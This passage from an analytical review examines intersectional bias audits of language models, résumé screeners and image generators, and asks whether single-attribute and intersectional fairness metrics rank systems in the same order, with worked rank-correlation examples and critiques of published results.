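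### What single-attribute tests of language models miss

Tests of individual texts show how often bias appears only when attributes are combined. In the word-replacement test by Souani and colleagues, which covered race, gender and body, 5.98% to 9.71% of the original texts that led to any bias did so only when two attributes changed together, depending on the pair. The highest figure was for body and gender. Another 4.64% to 14.04% led to bias only when a single attribute changed, so testing only combinations would also miss cases.

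The number of variants explains part of this. The researchers could create many more variants of a text by changing two attributes than by changing one, so there was a greater chance that at least one would change a model's output. Of the variants that did, 336,348 had two replacements and 70,630 had one.

A label that changes only when both attributes are replaced doesn't prove that the attributes interact inside the model. Suppose a model gives a review a score of 0.40 and labels scores of 0.50 or more as positive. If each replacement adds 0.06, one replacement gives 0.46 and both give 0.52. Only the double replacement changes the label, even though the effects on the score are additive. A single-attribute test would still miss the changed label, which may be what matters to the person affected.

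Some audits report compounding without comparing the combined gap with the sum of the single-attribute gaps. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, asked four language models to explain science and mathematics problems to students with different profiles. They found that the reading level of the explanations differed by up to 2.55 school grades between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles. They call the compounding non-additive because this gap is larger than any single attribute predicts, but additive effects would also produce a gap larger than that of any single attribute.

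As attributes were added to the profiles one at a time, the variance of the reading level rose from 3.77 to 5.31 over the first four steps. The variance would rise in this way if each attribute had a separate effect.

The effect of disability within each Indian caste category is more relevant evidence. Explanations for disabled students were simpler by 1.06 grades for Scheduled Tribes, 0.74 for the General category, 0.68 for Other Backward Classes and 0.54 for Scheduled Castes. If the effects were purely additive, these four numbers would be equal apart from noise. But they are not evidence that disadvantages consistently amplify each other, because the effect is smaller for Scheduled Castes than for the more privileged General category. The researchers tested 100 of 5,184 possible profiles, so the castes may also differ in their mix of other attributes.

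### Gender gaps that depend on race in résumé screening

Résumé audits provide clearer evidence of interaction because researchers can randomise the names. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale of 0 to 100. Each résumé had a randomly assigned name associated with Black women, Black men, white women or white men. The table gives each group's average score relative to white men, adjusted for the rest of the résumé.

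| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.379 | +0.223 |
| Men | −0.303 | 0 |

Black women score 0.156 points above white women, while Black men score 0.303 points below white men. Because these gaps run in opposite directions, the overall race gap is only 0.074 points, and the evidence for it is weak (p < 0.1). An auditor who checked race alone could easily miss the penalty for Black men. The gender gap, which favors women, is 0.682 points among Black candidates and 0.223 among white candidates, so the interaction contrast is 0.459. This contrast is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about twice the gender gap among white candidates, which was strongly significant (p < 0.001), and its standard error is only about 1.4 times as large.

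These results also show that the marginal gaps alone do not determine the intersectional score. The gender gap is 0.452, the race gap is 0.074 and half the contrast is 0.230, so the mean absolute difference is (2 × 0.452 + 0.230)/3 = 0.378. An auditor who knew the two gaps but not the contrast could conclude only that the score is at least 0.326.

The differences are small on a 100-point scale but can affect hiring. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would be hired. Compared with similar white men, the chance of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 percentage points higher for white women and 1.4 percentage points lower for Black men.

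The pattern also appears in models other than GPT-3.5. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, by the same researchers, reports that leading models systematically favour women and disadvantage Black men. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulated screening with models that search for matching résumés and also found discrimination, especially against Black men.

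The group affected can differ even between models from the same company. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports how many points, on a 100-point scale, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 added or subtracted for a well-qualified human resources candidate, relative to the same résumé without a name.

| Model and candidates | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, women | −6.0 | −4.8 | −5.4 |
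| Flash, men | −5.3 | −3.3 | −14.9 |
| Flash, women minus men | −0.7 | −1.5 | +9.5 |
| Pro, women | +2.0 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
| Pro, men | −6.4 | +0.8 | −1.6 |
| Pro, women minus men | +8.4 | −0.1 | +3.4 |

Averaged over race, both versions score women higher than men, by 2.4 points for Flash and 3.9 for Pro. Flash's gap comes entirely from low scores for white men, while most of Pro's comes from low scores for Black men. An employer who saw only the overall gender gap would not know which men were at a disadvantage. But these interactions passed only the exploratory significance test, and each race-gender group had just three first names, so the effect of one name could look like an effect of the whole group.

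The same audit also uses "intersectional bias" for any difference in score between a race-gender group and the résumé without a name. Flash scored an underqualified candidate 8.3 to 23.8 points lower when the résumé had a name from any of the six groups. Most of this drop is a penalty for having a name at all. Every group shares that penalty, so it is not evidence of interaction.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports almost perfect gender parity for GPT-4o, with an impact ratio of about 1.000. But the lowest ratio across combined race and gender groups was below 0.8 for every general-purpose model tested. This shows that a gender audit alone is not enough. It doesn't show that race and gender interact, because GPT-4o also had a substantial race disparity, and dividing groups further can only lower the minimum ratio or leave it unchanged. Another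 reason for caution is that the paper promotes a proprietary hiring model, Match Score, as the fairer alternative.

Some recent audits still report race and gender separately. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured how often 13 models answered "yes" to otherwise matching candidates. Ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and two, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.03 points), had no detectable gender gap. Gemini's result doesn't contradict the large gap among white candidates in the human resources test, because the two audits used different tasks. Opposite gender gaps within races can also cancel out, leaving an overall gap near zero.

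## Whether marginal and intersectional measures rank systems in the same order

An employer can use marginal scores to choose the fairer of two screening tools as long as intersectional scores would rank the tools in the same order. This can hold even when the marginal scores badly understate the intersectional disparity.

### Two coefficients and three comparisons

Spearman's coefficient compares the ranks that two measures give to the same systems. If n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks, then without ties:

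Spearman's coefficient = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1))

Kendall's coefficient looks at the systems two at a time. A pair is concordant if both measures put the same system ahead, and discordant if they disagree:

Kendall's coefficient = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs)/(n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose two measures rank five tools, and the second measure swaps first place with second and fourth with fifth. Four tools move by one place, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two of the ten pairs reverse, so Kendall's is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The same disagreement therefore looks larger on Kendall's scale. Kendall's coefficient also gives the share of reversed pairs, which here is (1 − 0.6)/2 = 20%.

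Neither coefficient accounts for where in the ranking the disagreement occurs. Swapping the best two tools lowers both coefficients as much as swapping the worst two, but only a change at the top affects which tool the employer buys.

Researchers apply rank comparisons to three different questions:

- Does the order change between a marginal disparity and an intersectional disparity? This matters to an auditor who has only single-attribute results.
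- Does the order change between two summary rules applied to the same cells, such as the maximum gap and the mean absolute difference?
- Does the order change when researchers add a second attribute to the test items, for example by turning "a woman" into "a Black woman"?

Evidence on one of these questions does not answer the others.

### A reversal with four cells

The selection rates below give opposite orders for two systems, P and Q. All cells count equally.

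| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.385 | 0.30 |
| Black men | 0.595 | 0.60 |
| White women | 0.415 | 0.60 |
| White men | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| Gender gap | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Race gap | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Half the interaction contrast | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Average marginal gap | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute difference between cells | 0.14 | 0.167 |
| Maximum gap between cells | 0.22 | 0.30 |

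System P is worse on the average marginal gap, but System Q is worse on both intersectional scores. Q selects Black women at a rate 20 to 30 percentage points below everyone else's, and the marginal averages reflect only part of that difference.

The formula for two binary attributes shows that the marginal gaps set a minimum mean absolute difference of 0.14 for P and 0.10 for Q. P's interaction is too small to raise its score above this minimum. Q's interaction adds 0.067, more than the 0.04 difference between the minimums, so the order reverses. Half of Q's interaction contrast is 0.20. If it were below 0.16, P would be worse on the mean absolute difference as well as on the marginal gaps.

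When the interaction is smaller than both marginal gaps in every system, these minimums equal the exact scores and therefore rank the systems correctly, but the plain average of the gaps may not.

A large interaction changes the ranking less if it is about the same size in every system. When half the interaction contrast is the same in all systems and exceeds all their marginal gaps, the mean absolute difference ranks the systems by their larger marginal gap alone. For example, if half the contrast is 0.30 in two systems, one with marginal gaps of 0.20 and 0.20 and the other with gaps of 0.25 and 0.05, their scores are 0.267 and 0.283. The second system scores higher because its larger gap is 0.25 rather than 0.20, even though its average gap is smaller.

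Agreement also depends on how much the marginal gaps vary between systems. If developers have trained every candidate to have almost no marginal gap, the remaining marginal differences are mostly noise, and the interaction between attributes determines the intersectional order. A marginal measure that closely matches the intersectional order for systems without this training may therefore match it poorly for systems with it.

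### Image generators scored both ways

Direct tests of the first question are rare. The best available data come from image generators, because two papers report gender, race and combined scores for the same systems using the same formula, the mean absolute difference between group shares. Their tables have enough data to calculate rank correlations.

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen and colleagues compared the original Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 13 debiased versions, five debiased for gender, four for race and four for both. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) compares Stable Diffusion with six models that can both interpret and generate images, using 50 occupational prompts and 160 images per prompt. It also tests several ways of debiasing one of the models, VILA-U, and these produce 11 distinct debiased results.

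The table shows Spearman's coefficient between each marginal score and the score for the eight gender-race cells. The last column uses the average of the marginal scores after dividing each by its ceiling, which is 1 for gender and 0.5 for race.

| Systems | Number | Gender | Race | Average of gender and race | Average after dividing by ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 and debiased versions | 14 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
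| Different generators | 7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| VILA-U and debiased versions | 12 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

Race scores predict the intersectional ranking better than gender scores do in all three sets. This is partly because race has four categories and gender has two, so a complete race imbalance raises the intersectional score more than a complete gender imbalance does. A generator that shows only men, with the four races equally common, scores 0.14 out of a maximum of 0.25, while one that shows only one race, with equal numbers of women and men, scores 0.21.

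This also explains why dividing by the ceilings helps. In a plain average, 0.5 for race counts as a moderate score, although it is the worst possible one. For example, Shen and colleagues' version trained for gender balance scores 0.23 for gender and 0.44 for race, while the version trained for racial balance scores 0.74 and 0.12. The gender-trained version has the better plain average (0.335 against 0.43) but the worse intersectional score (0.20 against 0.14). After division by the ceilings, the averages are 0.555 and 0.49, which rank the two versions in the same order as the intersectional scores.

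Among the VILA-U versions, the average of the gender and race scores favors a different version than the intersectional score does. The version with the lowest average, 0.375, scores 0.25 for gender and 0.50 for race. It shows women and men in fairly similar numbers but almost always depicts a single race for each occupation, and its intersectional score is 0.22. Another version has a slightly higher average, 0.39, but an intersectional score of 0.15, the best of the twelve. Among the Stable Diffusion versions, the one trained on both attributes is best on gender, race and the combination, so any of the three scores would lead to the same choice.

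Among the 14 Stable Diffusion versions, 80 pairs differ in intersectional score. Ranking by gender alone puts 18 of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with 7 for race alone, 8 for the plain average and 5 for the ceiling-adjusted average. The advantage of race over gender depends heavily on the two versions with the lowest race scores. Without them, Spearman's coefficient is 0.80 for race and 0.75 for gender.

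There are few systems, and most are versions of the same model. If the 14 versions were a random sample of generators, a coefficient of 0.64 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The seven different generators provide even less information. Four of them have the same intersectional score, 0.24, which is just below the ceiling, so the published scores do not distinguish between them.

The VILA-U table also contains at least one error. It gives one debiased version a race score of 0.51, but the formula cannot produce a score above 0.50 with four groups. Correcting the score to 0.50 would hardly change the rankings.

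All of these scores measure how often groups appear in images, so they provide little evidence about whether marginal measures would correctly rank hiring or lending systems. For those systems, the base metrics are rates and the ceilings behave differently. *Gender Shades* provides a small example with error rates for three classifiers, but the order of two of them depends on a probable misprint.

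### Methods that reduce bias on one attribute

Comparisons of bias-reduction methods could provide a larger test. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) applied 11 methods to four types of model on five data sets covering income, reoffending, loan default and healthcare use. They repeated each experiment with 20 random splits of the data. They measured the gap on each attribute and the maximum gap between cells, using selection rates, true positive rates and the average of the true and false positive rates.

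Reducing bias on one attribute increased the disparity on the other in 57.5% of cases on average, and in up to 88.3%. The increase was large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases on average. A method that ranks first for sex may therefore have got there by worsening the disparity for race, so its rank on sex is weak evidence about its intersectional rank.

Chen and colleagues investigated side effects and loss of accuracy, so their results do not amount to a rank correlation. A side effect on a second attribute need not change the order of the methods. For instance, if every method widened the race gap by the same amount, their order on race would stay the same. Their design would suit a direct test of whether the rankings agree, because they scored the same models on single attributes and on combinations.

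*ABCFair* (2024) describes a benchmark that also makes such a test possible, because it can track a method's fairness under several group definitions at once, including ones the method did not use in training. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) examines how fairness scores change when researchers group the users of a recommendation system by one, two or three attributes. It does this for only one model, so it provides no rankings of systems to compare.

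Gender rankings in particular may become less useful. *BiasIG* (2026) evaluated eight image generators and concluded that recent progress has reduced gender bias, but that racial and intersectional bias persist. As gender gaps shrink, differences in gender bias between generators will reveal less about the larger disparities that remain.

### Different rules for the same cells

Even an auditor with complete intersectional data must choose a rule for summarizing it, and that choice can change how the systems rank. Monnier and colleagues trained seven models to predict income on the Adult census data: three support vector classifiers, a decision tree, a random forest, and two other methods that combine many trees. They calculated each model's true positive rate for ten groups defined by sex and race, then ranked the models with several summary rules.

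Each of the seven models was the fairest under at least one rule. One support vector classifier had the smallest maximum gap but the most gaps above each threshold. The decision tree did poorly on rules that add up or square the gaps, but it had the fewest gaps above 0.2.

Some of this disagreement could be noise. The smallest sex-and-race groups in the Adult data contain few high earners, so their true positive rates are uncertain, and one person can move several gaps across a threshold. The rankings also come from a single set of models with default settings, so they show that the choice of rule can determine which model ranks first, but not how often it does.

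To measure typical agreement, Monnier and colleagues ranked 1,000 random sets of group rates with different rules. Kendall's coefficient between pairs of rules was 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. If ties are ignored, two rules ordered about 7% to 14% of pairs of sets in opposite ways with four groups and 11% to 26% with eight. Agreement generally kept falling as the number of groups increased to 20.

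When the researchers switched from ranking by the average distance from the mean to ranking by the largest distance from the mean, one set of rates moved 853 places out of 1,000. Switching from the average distance to the sum of pairwise gaps moved no set by more than 285 places.

Random rates are a harder test than many real systems, because a real classifier often treats cells that share an attribute similarly and random rates have no such pattern. The range of disparities also affects the result, since rules agree easily when some systems are much fairer than others. Real candidate systems for the same task may be closer in disparity than random sets of rates, which would make their order less stable.

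*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports several fairness scores for four language models that recommended films, each with two kinds of prompt. One score is labelled "MAD", which could mean either mean absolute difference or mean absolute deviation. It must be the mean absolute difference, because it is often larger than the standard deviation, and a mean absolute deviation cannot be.

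Across the eight combinations of model and prompt, Spearman's coefficient between the mean absolute difference and the maximum gap is 0.69, and Kendall's is 0.57. The two measures put 6 of the 28 pairs in opposite orders. The same combination ranks best on both measures, and the same one ranks worst. Llama 3.1 8B with one of the prompts has the third-lowest mean absolute difference (0.087) but the second-highest maximum gap (0.376), which suggests that a few groups are far from the rest.

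Disagreement between intersectional rules also limits how closely any one marginal measure can match them. If two rules have a Spearman coefficient of r with each other, no third measure can have a coefficient above √((1 + r)/2) with both. For r = 0.69, the limit is 0.92, so a marginal score that correlates at 0.9 with each rule is about as good a substitute for both as any single measure could be.

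The recommendation study also compared fairness between intersectional groups with fairness between individual users. The model that was fairest between groups was always the fairest between individuals when measured with the Gini coefficient or the Atkinson index, another measure of inequality, but not always when measured with the standard deviation. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* therefore suggests using individual scores to identify the fairest model when users' attributes are unknown. The study compared only a few models, and this result concerns only which one ranked first.

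### Adding a second attribute to test items

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* addresses the third question with a benchmark called ComFair. The researchers started with about 22,800 test items that mention one attribute and used GPT-5.2 to add others, producing 479,066 new items. For example, "the female employee" might become "the older female employee", with the rest of the sentence unchanged. Two experts checked a tenth of the items that passed an automatic filter and approved 93.5% of them.

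Ten language models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, completed four tasks:

- Recognition: decide whether a statement contains a stereotype or other bias.
- Selection: choose the correct or less biased answer from several options.
- Continuation: continue a text that invites a stereotype.
- Conversation: reply to a message that invites a stereotype.

The researchers scored the first two tasks by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of relevant items the model finds. For the other two tasks, GPT-5.2 rated the bias of each response from 0 to 100. They then ranked the models before and after adding attributes and calculated Spearman's coefficient to compare the rankings. They conclude that rankings "often become unstable" and that, in several settings, adding more than one attribute makes them even less consistent.

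The published scores for gender and race are more stable than this suggests. The table gives Spearman's coefficient between the original ranking and the ranking after one addition.

| Task | Gender items, "white" added | Gender items, "Black" added | Race items, "male" added | Race items, "female" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Selection | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
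| Continuation | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Conversation | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The median is 0.92. In all 16 comparisons for gender and race, the model that ranked first on the original items was still first, or tied for first, after the addition. The paper's broader conclusion also draws on other attributes, such as age and religion, and on items with more than two attributes, where the rankings may change more.

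The lowest coefficient, 0.83, is partly due to the models having very similar scores. In the Selection task, nine of the ten models had an original F1 between 0.92 and 0.99. DeepSeek's reasoning model fell from fourth place to eighth when the researchers added "Black", although its score dropped by only 0.012. The published rates of changed answers imply a few hundred items per comparison, so this drop is only a handful of answers.

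Changing the judge affected the order more than adding an attribute did. The researchers had people rate a sample of the responses. Spearman's coefficient between the GPT-5.2 and human rankings is 0.79 for gender and 0.67 for race on the original Continuation items, and 0.59 and 0.75 for Conversation. Some of the difference may come from the smaller human sample, but Llama 3.3 70B's score on gender items fell from 28.96 with GPT-5.2 to 18.54 with human raters, which moved it from eighth place to third.

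When the researchers added "female" to race items, none of Qwen3 8B's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, yet its Recognition F1 rose from 0.863 to 0.886. F1 on the same items cannot change if the answers and correct labels stay the same, so the two scores must come from at least partly different sets of items. A change in rank could therefore reflect the choice of items as well as the added attribute.

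Qwen3 8B's first place in Recognition is also doubtful evidence of fairness. Its F1 on gender items was 0.891 whether they mentioned no race, "white" or "Black", and again none of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A model that called every statement biased would get the same score if about 80% of the statements were biased.

### Good scores and small gaps

ComFair ranks models by their average accuracy or bias score, not by the gaps between groups, so a model with a low bias score can still treat groups differently. In the Conversation task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest bias score on gender items, 3.80. Its score was 2.11 when the items described white people and 1.21 when they described Black people, and this difference of 0.90 was the largest of any model. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a higher bias score on gender items, 5.62, but the smallest difference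 between the two groups, 0.12.

Across the ten models, Spearman's coefficient between the original bias score and the white–Black difference in this task is only 0.18. The high coefficients in the table therefore show that adding a second attribute usually changes the models' ranking by average score little, but not that marginal gaps rank models in the same order as gaps between intersectional cells.

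A ranking for one combination of attributes may not apply to another. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) tested six models on questions that combined race with gender or with socioeconomic status. When the text gave enough information to answer, models were more accurate on the race-and-status questions if the correct answer matched a stereotype, but five of the six were more accurate on the race-and-gender questions if the correct answer contradicted one.

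When the text did not give enough information to answer the question, the models usually said so correctly. This left few other answers from which to calculate disparities between groups. Boufaied and colleagues warn that the fairness measures are less informative then, and a ranking based on so few answers could easily change in another run.
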